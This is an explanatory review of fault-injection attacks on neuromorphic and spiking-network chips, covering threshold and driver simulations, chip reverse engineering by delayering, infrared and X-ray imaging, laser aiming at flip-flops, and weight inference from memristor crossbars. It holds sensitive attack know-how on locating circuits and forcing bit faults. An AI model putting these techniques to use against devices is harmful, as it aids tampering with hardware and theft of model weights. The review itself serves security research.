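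In *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, a longer version of the study published in a journal in January 2022, Nagarajan, Li and colleagues tested another way of changing the threshold. They distinguished the threshold's value from its range, the distance between the reset voltage and the threshold, which is 8 mV for excitatory neurons and 5 mV for inhibitory ones. Changing the range by up to 50% in either direction, in both layers at once, reduced accuracy by at most 2.7%, which happened when the range was increased by 30%. The team attributes this loss to neurons taking longer to fire, which increases the time between the pulses of connected neurons and so reduces how much each pulse changes the connections. The network therefore learns more slowly and would need more training to catch up.

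This matches the circuit more closely, because the circuit's membrane also climbs from a reset voltage to a threshold. It also explains why the loss is so small. If the reset voltage stays fixed, even a 50% change in the inhibitory range keeps the threshold between −42.5 mV and −37.5 mV, where one pulse still triggers one spike. Whether an attack on the thresholds reduces the network's accuracy by 2.7% or 85% seems to depend mostly on how the experimenter converts volts on a chip into numbers in BindsNET.

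The whole-chip attack has the same problem. The journal version describes it as a change to theta and to the threshold range, and repeats the loss of 84.93% from the conference paper. But in the journal version, changing the range alone caused a loss of at most 2.7%, and changing theta alone caused at most 1.9%. Two such mild changes together probably wouldn't reduce the network to chance accuracy. More likely, the team changed the threshold's value, as in the conference paper, and mislabelled the method. In that case, the black-box attack appears strong because of the same conversion that makes the aimed attacks on the layers appear strong. Aimed and unaimed attacks on the thresholds might still be about equally effective on a real chip, but both could be weak.

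### What the simulated driver attack changed

The result for the drivers is even less certain. Nagarajan and colleagues describe theta as the change in a neuron's membrane voltage for each input pulse, which is what a driver controls. In BindsNET, theta is something else. According to BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, it is an addition to the threshold that grows each time the neuron itself fires:

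neuron fires when v ≥ v_thr + θ.

Diehl and Cook introduced this term to stop a few neurons from dominating. It makes a neuron that fires often harder to trigger, so the others can learn. The input pulses enter the equations separately, as a step added to the membrane voltage v. The journal version is inconsistent on this point, because its parameter list labels theta the "adaptive threshold voltage increment" and gives it a value of 0.05, the BindsNET default.

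If this is the number the team changed, the experiment altered how fast a neuron's threshold rises as the neuron fires, not the strength of the pulses. A 20% reduction would change that rise by only one hundredth of a millivolt per spike, so a loss of 1.5% is unsurprising, and we can learn little from it about an attack on real drivers.

The change is also too small for the attack it represents. The conference paper varied theta by up to 20%, the same percentage as the change in supply voltage, although the team's circuit simulation showed the current changing by 32%. The worst case reported in the journal version is a 30% reduction, with a loss of 1.9%. That reduction is nearly the right size, but it is still applied to theta.

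Weakening the pulses properly could have a far larger effect. In the circuit, the driver's switch responds to pulses from other neurons, so drivers may carry signals between layers as well as from the image. An inhibitory neuron in the software needs 20 mV to fire and normally receives 22.5 mV. An 11% reduction would nearly use up that margin, and a 32% reduction would leave only 15.3 mV, so a single pulse would no longer trigger the neuron. The attack on the drivers would then silence the inhibitory layer, much as the threshold attack appears to do, and might be one of the strongest of the five. If the laser hit only the drivers at the image input, the inhibitory layer would keep its full-size pulses and the effect could be much milder. Location could therefore matter a good deal here, but the published simulations do not test it.

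The missing effect also distorts the whole-chip result. In the circuit, weaker pulses more than offset the lower threshold, so a neuron on a reduced supply fires later. If theta has almost no influence in the software, this offset disappears and the whole-chip attack becomes nearly the same experiment as the attack on both layers, which would explain why the two losses, 84.93% and 85.65%, are so close.

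### An attack on learning

The attacks also take place while the network is learning. Nagarajan and colleagues describe corrupting "critical training parameters", and they ran their experiments during training on the 1,000 images. Sorrentino and colleagues instead summarise the work as causing incorrect predictions during inference, when a trained network is in use. The difference matters for an attacker with a finished device, because most of the networks described so far are trained before they are put on the chip and have fixed weights. Briefly disturbing such a chip cannot damage what the network has learned. The simulated attacks apply most directly to chips that keep learning after they leave the factory. Sorrentino and colleagues cite separate work by Nazari and others that identifies changes to membrane thresholds as a risk on chips of this kind.

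In the journal version, shifting the thresholds for only a quarter of the training period reduced accuracy by 32% when the attack covered both layers, 30% for the inhibitory layer alone and 28% for the excitatory layer alone. This suggests that an attacker who does not know the network's state could do harm without acting throughout training, although a quarter of training is still much longer than a laser pulse or a voltage glitch.

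The figure for the excitatory layer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The journal version reports that shifting that layer's thresholds throughout training lowers accuracy by at most 7.32%, and that longer attacks do more harm. An attack lasting a quarter of the time should therefore lower accuracy by less than 7.32%, not by 28%. The amount of training may explain the discrepancy. The journal version mentions both 1,000 and 60,000 training images. Both versions give a baseline accuracy of 75.92%, but the conference paper gives it for 1,000 images and the journal version for 60,000. The learning rates also differ, at 0.0004 for incoming pulses and 0.0002 for outgoing ones in the conference paper, and 0.0001 and 0.01 in the journal version. It would be a coincidence for such different training to produce the same accuracy to two decimal places.

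The team simulates the laser only as a change in the supply voltage near its target. They also assume that the disturbance stays in one layer, either because each layer has its own supply or because the capacitance of the power wiring keeps it from spreading. On a real chip, the laser would also free charge directly in the transistors it hits, which might discharge a membrane or make a neuron fire even if the supply voltage stayed the same.

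### Choosing which neuron fails

Independent simulations suggest that moderate changes to a threshold are often harmless in a trained network. In *SpikeFI*, Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024) disturbed individual neurons in two spiking networks. One recognised digits from N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded with a camera that reports changes in brightness as pulses, and was normally 97.8% accurate. The other recognised hand gestures and was normally 86.4% accurate. Changing a single neuron's threshold had a noticeable effect only in the output layer. In the digit network, accuracy began to fall only when the threshold dropped to about 40% of its normal value or rose above 200%. Both changes are much larger than the 18% shift in the circuits of Nagarajan and colleagues. In the gesture network, however, even small threshold changes in the output layer reduced accuracy.

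The comparison is limited because Spyrou and colleagues varied the threshold of one neuron at a time, whereas the most damaging attacks of Nagarajan and colleagues shifted a whole layer. Many small shifts together could do damage that a single one does not. The networks also differ in structure, since the digit network in *SpikeFI* has several layers trained with labelled examples and does not depend on a matching set of inhibitory neurons.

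Spyrou and colleagues also compared neurons that stop firing with neurons that never stop, and the location of the fault made a large difference. In the output layer of their digit network, each neuron stands for one digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron fires most. If one neuron stops firing, the network misreads its digit but still recognises the other nine, so accuracy falls by about 10%. If one never stops firing, the network gives that neuron's digit as the answer for every image, and accuracy drops to about 10%.

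The fault lowers accuracy no more than the simulated whole-chip attack does. But an attacker who could find the output neuron for the digit 7 and keep it firing would make the network answer 7 every time. Changing the whole chip's supply voltage gives an attacker no comparable way to target one neuron. Spyrou and colleagues imposed the fault in software, so they did not show that a laser could hold a real neuron in that state. Nagarajan and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, and none of their five attacks tried to produce a chosen digit.

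## How is a chip's layout recovered, and what does each stage show?

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest finding the current drivers by invasive reverse engineering, in which a laboratory takes a chip apart layer by layer, photographs each layer and works out the circuit from the pictures. This destroys the chip, so the attacker needs at least one spare. Every chip of a given design revision has the same layout, so a map of the spare also fits the target.

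*SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. It divides the process of recovering a netlist, the list of a chip's components and the connections between them, from a finished chip into five stages. Errors in one stage carry over into the next. Someone who only wants to know where to aim a laser may not need all five stages.

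### The five stages

A chip has transistors on the silicon at the bottom and several layers of metal wiring above them. Short vertical connectors called vias link each layer to the next.

In the first stage, sample preparation, the laboratory removes the package to expose the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. A photograph of the die, called a die shot, shows the chip's size and may show its larger blocks. On many chips, however, the top metal layer is a regular grid that distributes power and hides the logic below, as Huang describes in *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023).

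The laboratory often cuts through another copy of the chip to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. It uses this cross-section as a guide when removing the layers one at a time. It is hard to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth. If the removal is uneven, one area still has residue on it when another has already lost part of the layer the laboratory wanted to photograph. This damage is irreversible, so a perfect result takes several copies of the chip.

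The second stage is imaging, usually with a scanning electron microscope. It can resolve details far too small for an ordinary light microscope, but it captures only a small area at a time, so the laboratory takes many overlapping images. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for scoring attacks that involve reverse engineering, puts the number at up to 1,000. Dust may hide a via in an image, and residue from the first stage can collect electric charge under the microscope's beam, which spoils the image around it.

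Software then stitches the pictures into one mosaic per layer and stacks the mosaics so that each via meets the wires it connects. Small errors in placing neighbouring pictures can add up across a mosaic, so some programs position many pictures at once. An error as wide as the gap between two wires can attach a via to the wrong wire. After this third stage, the attacker has the layout as a set of unlabelled pictures showing where everything is.

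In the fourth stage, recognition, software marks the wires, vias and transistors in the mosaics, which people once did by hand on printed images. This is easier for digital chips because designers assemble them from standard cells, ready-made logic gates and storage elements that recur many times. A program can compare each patch of the image with a library of known cells. If no library exists for the manufacturing process, the program can build one from repeating patterns. The result is a list of cells and their positions on the die.

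If the recognition program misses a short piece of wire, the netlist gets an open circuit, and if it merges two neighbouring wires, the netlist gets a short circuit. Researchers often grade programs by how well the marked area overlaps the true one, but a gap of a few pixels barely lowers that score even though it breaks a connection. Programs tuned to one chip also tend to do badly on another, because shapes and materials differ between manufacturing processes, and image brightness and contrast differ between laboratories. Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will have to keep correcting the output by hand.

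Netlist extraction, the last stage, follows the wires and vias from cell to cell. The resulting netlist is flat, meaning it lists the gates and their connections but not the modules they belong to. Hepp and colleagues call everything up to this point physical reverse engineering. Functional reverse engineering is the later attempt to work out what the gates do, for example by grouping densely connected gates and comparing each group with known modules. Almost all published algorithms for this assume an error-free netlist, which a real chip is unlikely to yield. Software that classified 99.999% of ten million vias correctly would still get 100 wrong.

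### What it takes to find a driver

Whether such errors matter depends on what the attacker is looking for. A misidentified via can ruin an analysis of what a circuit computes, but it doesn't affect where the circuit is on the die. To aim a laser, the attacker has to locate and identify the right block. A complete netlist can help with this, but there is often a quicker way. Hepp and colleagues' scoring system accounts for this by rating an attack partly on the reverse-engineering result it requires, from a die shot to a full account of the chip's functions.

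An attacker whose target is in digital logic may well need the netlist. Layout software places thousands of similar cells wherever the wiring and timing work out best, so the storage elements that hold a particular value look like many others nearby. The attacker has to follow the connections to tell them apart. Karadağ and colleagues list searching for fault-injection targets as one use of a recovered netlist.

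Analog neurons and their drivers should be recognisable much earlier, judging by how designers build neuromorphic chips. The nearest evidence comes from infrared images of ordinary chips and supports only part of this inference.

Repetition helps an attacker locate analog neurons in a chip's layout. A layer of 100 neurons contains the same small circuit 100 times, probably in a regular row or block. The circuits that serve an array also have to connect to its edges. In a memristor crossbar, the inputs and the summed currents use different edges, so the drivers and the neurons are likely to form strips on different sides of the grid. An attacker who finds a large, uniform rectangle on the die would know to search along its borders for these circuits.

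Size should also help, because analog circuits need capacitors, which take up a lot of room. The simpler neuron that Nagarajan and colleagues simulated has a membrane capacitor of 1 picofarad. Metal capacitors on a chip typically provide one or two femtofarads per square micrometre, so a metal one this large would cover 500 to 1,000 square micrometres, a square 22 to 32 micrometres on a side. A logic gate is often only one or two micrometres tall. A capacitor made from transistor gates would be several times smaller than a metal one, but still large beside a logic gate.

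The driver may have its own landmark, the resistor that sets its current, which works out at about 3.1 megohms. A square of the usual high-resistance material has roughly 1,000 ohms whatever its size, so the resistor would need about 3,100 squares in a row. Designers would fold such a long, thin strip into a zigzag. This landmark isn't reliable, though, because a designer can use a transistor instead or share one resistor among many drivers.

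A strip of repeated cells beside an array could contain drivers, neurons or converters. To find out which, the attacker would need detailed images of a few cells on every layer, which is much less work than imaging the whole chip. If 1,000 images cover a die of 3 by 3 millimetres, each covers about 95 by 95 micrometres. That is enough for several of the neurons described above, so a handful of well-placed images per layer might be enough. The simulated driver has only three transistors and a resistor, so someone who knows analog circuits could trace it by eye. Automatic recognition would help less, because a library of standard cells contains logic gates, not current mirrors.

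So for the drivers, the attacker would go through the first three stages on a small part of the die and do the rest by hand. The network's excitatory and inhibitory layers are harder targets. They are the same size, and if the designer used one circuit for both, the two blocks would look alike. The attacker could then tell them apart only by their wiring, because an excitatory neuron has many incoming connections and an inhibitory neuron has one. This would require tracing at least some of the connections, which means recovering part of the netlist.

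Making the network answer 7 every time is even harder, because the layout might show ten identical output neurons without showing which one stands for 7. In Diehl and Cook's design, neurons acquire their digits during training, so which neuron stands for 7 depends on the stored weights rather than the arrangement of the circuits. On a digital spiking chip, it may be impossible to identify neurons from the layout at all, because one arithmetic circuit can do the work of many neurons in turn, in which case the chip has no array of neurons.

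### Infrared images through the back of the chip

Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through. Many phone chips sit face down on the circuit board with their backs exposed. An infrared-sensitive camera can photograph the lowest layer of metal, just above the transistors, through the back of such a chip. The chip can stay on its board and keep working afterwards.

Huang photographed a touchscreen controller from an older iPhone this way. The image showed several channels of data converters, arrays of memory and a large area of standard cells visible only as a texture. Data converters are partly analog, so this is some evidence that repeated analog blocks can be recognized before anyone has identified any gates.

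A second chip, 8 millimetres wide and made in a 55-nanometre process, is a closer parallel to a neuromorphic chip. At higher magnification, Huang could make out its sense amplifiers, which read the cells of a memory array. Like a crossbar's drivers, they are small circuits repeated along the edge of a large array. But memory is a standard component, so an engineer expects to find sense amplifiers beside it. An attacker might see a similar strip on an unfamiliar neuromorphic chip and not know what it does.

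The images were too coarse to show individual logic gates. One pixel in the touchscreen image covers 1.67 micrometres, while a typical gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. Huang reduced the pixel size to 1.13 micrometres on the second chip, which is about as fine as light of this wavelength allows.

For this method, Huang adapted an inspection camera that costs about $180, compared with roughly a million dollars for a commercial laser-scanning instrument. The aim was to let owners check a chip for hidden circuits without trusting the vendor. Because the images show only the larger structures, Huang (2023) proposes combining them with the chip's self-tests. The same images could give an attacker a first map of the chip's blocks. The method doesn't work through moulded plastic, but an attacker who plans to use a laser has to open the package anyway.

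### X-ray images without delayering

Electrons do not travel far into a chip, so an electron microscope can photograph only the surface. X-rays pass through all of the chip's layers, but no available lens focuses them finely enough for structures this small, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in EPFL's *X-ray world record*. Researchers use ptychography instead. They move the sample through the beam in small, overlapping steps, record how it scatters the X-rays at each step, and compute an image from the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

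*High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and colleagues, 2017) reported a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The team used the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron, which is a building-sized accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Images of one sample, from an Intel processor, showed individual transistors and wires about 45 nanometres wide. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the processor's manufacturing technology as 22-nanometre.

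The X-ray imaging was "non-destructive" in that it left the sample undamaged, but cutting out the sample destroyed the chip. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible*, the team cut out a piece about 10 micrometres across because its equipment could not examine an entire chip. An attacker would lose the chip, as with delayering, but would avoid the distortions caused by uneven surfaces.

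A variant called laminography suits flat samples better. The sample turns around a tilted axis, so the X-rays pass through about the same amount of material at every angle. Holler's group used laminography to image a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, according to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The tilt leaves some viewing directions uncovered, so details along the depth of the chip can remain ambiguous. This could make a netlist harder to recover, since the vias run in that direction.

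Time is a greater obstacle than resolution. Kang, Wu and colleagues estimated that a region of 100 by 100 by 5 micrometres would take more than two months to scan and reconstruct. The microcontroller in *DeepLaser* measured 3 by 3 millimetres, or 900 such regions, so imaging all of it at that rate would take over 150 years. Much of the work is computing. For one piece of a 16-nanometre chip, the team spent 12.5 hours collecting data and 362 hours on eight GPUs turning the scattering patterns into flat images, which it then had to combine into a 3D volume.

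The team then trained a neural network to work from a twelfth as many viewing angles, which reduced the total time 108-fold. Even if that speedup held for a whole chip, the microcontroller would take more than a year. The speedup may not hold, because the training images came from the same chip, and the network would need retraining for a chip with very different wiring patterns. The method that Kang, Jiang and colleagues published the following year needs no such training images, but it reduced the time by at most a factor of 9.6.

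In 2024, the Swiss group and its partners imaged a piece of a commercial 7-nanometre-generation chip, less than 5 micrometres across, at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Tiny movements of the beam had been blurring their images, so they took many short exposures and grouped those in which the beam was in the same position. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours and that an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory shorten it to one. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) still describes such methods as too slow for large-scale inspection of microchips. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, January 2026) cites the same 4-nanometre result and describes new optics for the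 upgraded synchrotron.

Other results from 2026 improve speed or robustness. The US Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes an X-ray microscope that resolves less than 10 nanometres and works 20 times faster than its predecessor. In November, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, imaged part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller. Errors in the recorded scan positions had made the usual two-step reconstruction unusable, but they recovered the chip's structure by fitting a single three-dimensional model to all the measurements at once. They still needed a synchrotron and a die that had been exposed and thinned from the back.

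X-ray imaging is also possible in an ordinary laboratory, at a lower resolution. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) first thinned a sample of a 130-nanometre chip to six circuit layers and a little silicon. They then imaged it at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, enough to show wires 160 nanometres wide. They covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector, and estimate that two hours would have given a similar image. The commercial X-ray tools they list typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, so they could not show wiring this fine.

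| Method | Finest detail | Area covered | What happens to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared through the back (Huang) | About 1 micrometre | Whole die | Stays intact if the back is exposed |
| Electron microscopy after delayering | A few nanometres | Whole die, in many small images | Destroyed |
| Synchrotron X-rays, 2024 record (EPFL) | 4 nanometres | A piece under 5 micrometres across | Piece cut out |
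| Laboratory X-rays (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75 to 80 nanometres | About 25 by 10 micrometres | Thinned |

None of the X-ray methods in the table would be practical for searching a whole die for the drivers. They would be more useful for identifying a block the attacker had already found in an infrared image or die shot, because imaging a few micrometres may be enough to see how one cell works.

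Finding the part of a chip to study may become easier. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States found the boundary between two regions of a chip by using live X-ray images to choose where to scan next. Visiting researchers often spend much of their time at a synchrotron looking for the feature they want to study. An attacker looking for the edge of a neuron array would have a similar task, although finding a boundary does not reveal what lies on either side of it.

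### How far the published methods reach

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, after a length in nanometres. Karadağ and colleagues found that papers on recovering netlists from chips mostly cover nodes from 180 down to 28 nanometres, which appeared between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that came into use around 2012. None covers gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, which followed around 2022. Another 39 papers do not give the node.

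The 65-nanometre circuits that Nagarajan and colleagues simulated are well within the range of process nodes that researchers have covered, but the newest AI accelerators are outside it. X-ray images of 16- and 7-nanometre chips don't close this gap, because they show only a few micrometres of wiring clearly, far less than is needed to recover the chip's netlist. The node may matter less to someone who only wants to locate a large analog block, because capacitors and arrays remain much bigger than the smallest transistors.

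The published record may also understate what some organisations can do. Preparing and imaging a chip for full netlist recovery can require scarce specialists and equipment worth millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say this concentrates practical use in national security and supply-chain assurance. Only 10% of the papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations released any data or software, compared with 19% of the rest.

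Karadağ and colleagues also examined 30 sets of software, images or other data that researchers had released, and could reproduce the key results with only seven. Most of the other attempts failed because the test images, netlists or scoring tools were missing, though every program they could obtain did run. Outsiders have therefore neither confirmed nor refuted most of the methods.

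## How much does a recovered layout help in aiming a fault?

The clearest measured case is an attack on a circuit that computes AES, a standard cipher. In 2014 and 2015, Franck Courbon and colleagues recovered part of a chip's layout and used it to aim a laser at the circuit. A later paper reports that this cut the attack time by a factor of several hundred, although the layout accounts for only part of the saving. Nobody appears to have made the same measurement on a neural-network chip.

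### One chip to map, another to attack

The method needs two copies of the chip. In *Increasing the efficiency of laser fault injections*, Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues (2014) looked for flip-flops, which each store one bit while a chip is working. An AES circuit keeps its key and intermediate results in them. The team stripped one chip from the front, destroying it, and photographed what remained with an electron microscope. Software then found the flip-flops in the images, which gave the team a map of their positions. The team kept the second chip working, exposed its back to the laser, and used an infrared camera to align the chip with the map.

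This required much less than a full netlist. Courbon (2018) explains in the lecture slides *From an overview of hardware reverse engineering techniques to the practical evaluation* that the preparation removed all the wiring and even the gates that switch the transistors on and off. It left only the transistors' active regions, the patches of silicon through which their current flows. These patches show roughly how many transistors a cell has and how they are arranged, but not how they connect, so the team could not tell what any cell computed.

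Instead, the team guessed that flip-flops were the cells with the most transistors. Courbon's example of a bank card's chip supports this guess. The chip has about 200,000 standard cells of some 600 types, with between 2 and about 26 transistors each, and a flip-flop typically has more than 20. Once the software has one example of a flip-flop, it can find the rest by their shape. The guess could be wrong for some cells, but a mistake wastes only a few laser shots on a cell that stores nothing. An attacker can also check the guess against the number of copies of the cell, the chip's datasheet or a side channel.

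The same guess would not find a spiking network's current drivers, because the one that Nagarajan and colleagues simulated has only three transistors.

### Setting and clearing a single bit

In a companion paper, *Adjusting laser injections for fully controlled faults*, Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues (2014) tested how precisely a laser could control a flip-flop. They wrote a value into an 8-bit register on a 90-nanometre chip, fired the laser and read the value back. By choosing where to aim, they could force a bit to 1 or 0 with a 100% success rate.

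The choice depends on two kinds of transistor in the flip-flop, which lie in separate columns on the silicon. PMOS transistors connect a point in the circuit to the supply voltage, and NMOS transistors connect it to ground. A shot over the PMOS side changed a 0 to a 1, and a shot over the NMOS side changed a 1 to a 0, so moving the shot a few micrometres within one flip-flop could reverse its effect.

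The attacker could also control the fault by changing the beam's energy. Clearing a bit took less energy than setting one, so at a suitably low energy the laser could only clear bits. The attacker could then reset the register to zero without distinguishing the two sides of each flip-flop.

The team did not need a recovered layout to get these results. It found the register by scanning the whole chip with a large spot, then scanned an area of 30 by 38 micrometres in finer steps. It exposed the transistors only afterwards, and found that the two kinds of fault lined up with the two kinds of transistor. The comparison also showed that half the flip-flops had the setting side to the left of the clearing side, and the others had it to the right. An attacker with a recovered layout could know in advance which way round a particular flip-flop is.

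Forcing a bit to a known value can also reveal what it was before. If the attacker forces a bit to 0 and the output doesn't change, the bit was probably 0 already. This is called a safe-error attack. *Combining image processing and laser fault injections for characterizing a hardware AES* (Courbon, Fournier and colleagues, 2015) names safe-error attacks and differential fault analysis as two uses of its method. Differential fault analysis recovers a cipher's key by comparing correct and faulty outputs.

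### How much of the speed-up came from the map

The "several hundred" figure comes from Hepp and colleagues, who use the two-chip attack as a case study. They attribute it to knowing the flip-flops' positions, the AES implementation and its timing, but do not say how much each contributed.

The contributions of the layout and of timing knowledge are likely to multiply, because an attacker who has neither must try many moments at every position. To take invented numbers, if a map cut the positions to a thirtieth and timing knowledge cut the moments to a tenth, the attack would be 300 times faster, but the map alone would have made it only 30 times faster. The reported factor is therefore an upper estimate of what the layout added.

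The saving also depends on how large an area the attacker would otherwise have to search. The bank card's chip measures about 6 by 8 millimetres, so a scan in 1-micrometre steps would have about 48 million positions. An AES circuit alone can be much smaller. Dutertre, Beroulle and colleagues (2018), in *Laser Fault Injection at the CMOS 28 nm Technology Node*, scanned all of one that measured about 200 by 130 micrometres. They used the same step size, which gave roughly 26,000 positions, and found thousands of places where the laser caused a single-bit fault. An attacker who already knows which block to hit may therefore gain little from a map of the cells inside it.

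A recent attack on a microcontroller shows how much it helps just to know a target's location. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, wanted to change particular bits in a register on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 but did not know where the register was. Switching transistors give off a little infrared light, so Plin photographed the chip while it repeatedly changed different bits and compared the images. This narrowed the search to a few candidate regions. The laser scan that found how to set two of the bits then covered 82.3 square micrometres, about 1/16,600 of the chip's roughly 1.37 square millimetres of logic.

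That ratio overstates the time saved. An attacker without the images would probably start with a coarse scan instead of searching the whole area finely, and collecting the images took about 11 hours for each of five comparisons. The benefit of knowing a precise location also depended on the attacker's goal. Plin could set the two bits only at two sites about 1.7 micrometres apart, but could clear bits at positions spread over an area of 53 by 25 micrometres. Someone who only wanted to clear the register could have found it with a much rougher map.

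### When the spot is larger than a transistor

A recovered layout helps an attacker aim a fault only as precisely as the laser can be focused. The infrared light that passes through silicon cannot be focused to a spot much smaller than 1 micrometre. Because transistors have shrunk, a beam of that width, which covered one transistor on a secure chip from 2002, covers a whole logic gate on one from 2018 (Dutertre, 2018, *Hardware attacks*).

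The table compares the spot with the storage cell under it in five experiments. The last column is calculated from the published sizes, assuming a circular spot.

| Chip generation | Storage cell | Cell size (micrometres) | Spot width (micrometres) | Cell area ÷ spot area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 nm (2002) | Memory cell | 20 × 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 250 nm (2013) | Memory cell | 9 × 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 90 nm (2014) | Flip-flop | 3 × 9 | 1 | 34 |
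| 40 nm (2015) | Flip-flop | 4 × 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 28 nm (2018) | Flip-flop | 1.2 × 4.5 | 1 | 7 |

At 28 nanometres, a flip-flop is still about seven times as large as the smallest spot, but each of its transistors is smaller than the spot. If the flip-flop has 20 transistors, each takes up about 0.27 square micrometres, and the spot covers roughly three of them. At 90 nanometres, the spot covered less than one transistor.

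As a result, the beam might reach a neighbouring flip-flop and change more than one bit, or it might cover both the setting and clearing sides of one flip-flop, so that the attacker could no longer choose whether to set or clear the bit. Dutertre and colleagues tested for both problems on a 28-nanometre chip.

The first target was a block of 64 flip-flops packed closely together. With a 1-micrometre spot, 96 of 136 faults changed a single bit and the other 40 changed two. Doubling the energy hardly altered the proportion. A 5-micrometre spot is larger than three of these flip-flops, yet at low energy it too changed only one bit at a time. At about twelve times the energy that produced the first fault, only 9 of 31 faults changed a single bit, and one shot changed eight. The setting and clearing sides still overlapped at only a few points.

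The AES circuit on the same chip was a more realistic target because it was running during the test. With the 5-micrometre spot, 19,413 of 26,380 faults, or 73.6%, changed a single bit. The team had expected a lower rate from a spot that large. Most of the remaining faults were much bigger, typically affecting five to eight bytes.

The arrangement of the flip-flops may explain the high rate. In the earlier tests, the laser changed several bits at once only where flip-flops lay side by side, and never in a second group that the team had placed in a line. In an ordinary circuit, other gates often separate one flip-flop from the next. If the arrangement is the cause, a map gains a new use as chips shrink, because it shows which flip-flops have no close neighbour and can therefore be targeted with the least risk of changing other bits.

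Dutertre and colleagues expect single-bit faults to remain possible on chips made with smaller manufacturing processes. But their evidence comes from one 28-nanometre test chip, and the newest AI accelerators use much more advanced processes.

### Aiming at a regular array

In a large array, the attacker can often work out a position by counting along it. In the flash-memory attack in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, for example, moving the laser along one axis selected one bit after another, while moving it along the other axis did not change which bit failed. The 32 bits of a word spanned a 1,400-micrometre scan, so each bit had a strip about 44 micrometres wide, wider than the 15-micrometre laser spot.

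The spot was far larger than a memory cell, but it only had to be narrower than the strip. An infrared photograph was enough to outline the memory, without tracing wires or identifying gates. On such a chip, it is harder to decide which of a network's many bits are worth changing. *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont et al., 2023) used simulations to choose the most sensitive bits, which requires knowledge of the model instead of the layout.

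A memristor crossbar is even more regular, but its cells hold analog values, and the attacker has to separate one cell's effect from its neighbours'. Rahman and Burleson simulated a crossbar on a 45-nanometre process, with 256 rows, 128 columns, and a memristor in series with a transistor in each cell. They consider it impractical to pinpoint single memristors, so their attacker sweeps a spot of 1 to 50 micrometres across the array in overlapping steps and watches the column currents.

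Under these assumptions, a detailed layout would add little once the attacker has found the crossbar. A change in a column's current shows which column the laser has reached, and the attacker can estimate the row by counting steps from the edge. The attacker still lacks a beam narrow enough to hit only one cell.

### Inferring a weight from a disturbed current

The first simulation tested whether a disturbance could reveal a stored weight. Rahman and Burleson treated the memristors as plain resistors of 5 to 20 kilohms (kΩ), injected currents of 10 to 40 microamperes (µA) to imitate the laser, and recorded how much the column's output changed. From the results they derived a formula for the resistance in kilohms:

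R = 1.501 × |slope| − 1.47.

They describe the slope as the change in output for a given injected current. In their table of results, the slope decreases as resistance increases, although they write that it increases. When the injected current rises from 10 to 40 µA, the output rises by 6.96 µA for a 5 kΩ memristor but by only 2.10 µA for a 20 kΩ memristor.

The formula doesn't work with the slope defined this way. For a 10 kΩ memristor, the output rises by 3.93 µA when the injected current rises by 30 µA, a slope of 0.131. The formula then gives 1.501 × 0.131 − 1.47 = −1.27 kΩ, which is impossible for an ordinary resistor. Dividing the change in injected current by the change in output instead gives a slope of 30 / 3.93 = 7.63, and the formula gives 9.99 kΩ. This definition works for all five resistances.

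| Actual resistance | Rise in output (µA) | 30 µA ÷ rise in output | Resistance from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kΩ | 6.96 | 4.31 | 5.00 kΩ |
| 10 kΩ | 3.93 | 7.63 | 9.99 kΩ |
| 12 kΩ | 3.34 | 8.98 | 12.01 kΩ |
| 15 kΩ | 2.73 | 10.99 | 15.02 kΩ |
| 20 kΩ | 2.10 | 14.29 | 19.97 kΩ |

The corrected formula also makes physical sense. Rearranged, it gives the fraction of the injected current that reaches the output as 1.501 / (R + 1.47), which is almost exactly the fraction that would flow through a resistor R in parallel with a second path of about 1.5 kΩ. The higher the memristor's resistance, the more current takes the second path, so a smaller output change means a higher resistance. The mistake therefore seems to be in the description of the slope, and the weight inference still works within the simulation.

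The reported 99.7% accuracy is for estimating a single resistance. For a 10 kΩ memristor, the error was 0.3% when the injected currents stayed within the range used to derive the formula, and 5.75% when they exceeded it. Because 10 kΩ was one of the five resistances used to derive the formula, a 17 kΩ memristor is a better test. Its error was 2.35% with two injected currents and 0.35% with more than two.

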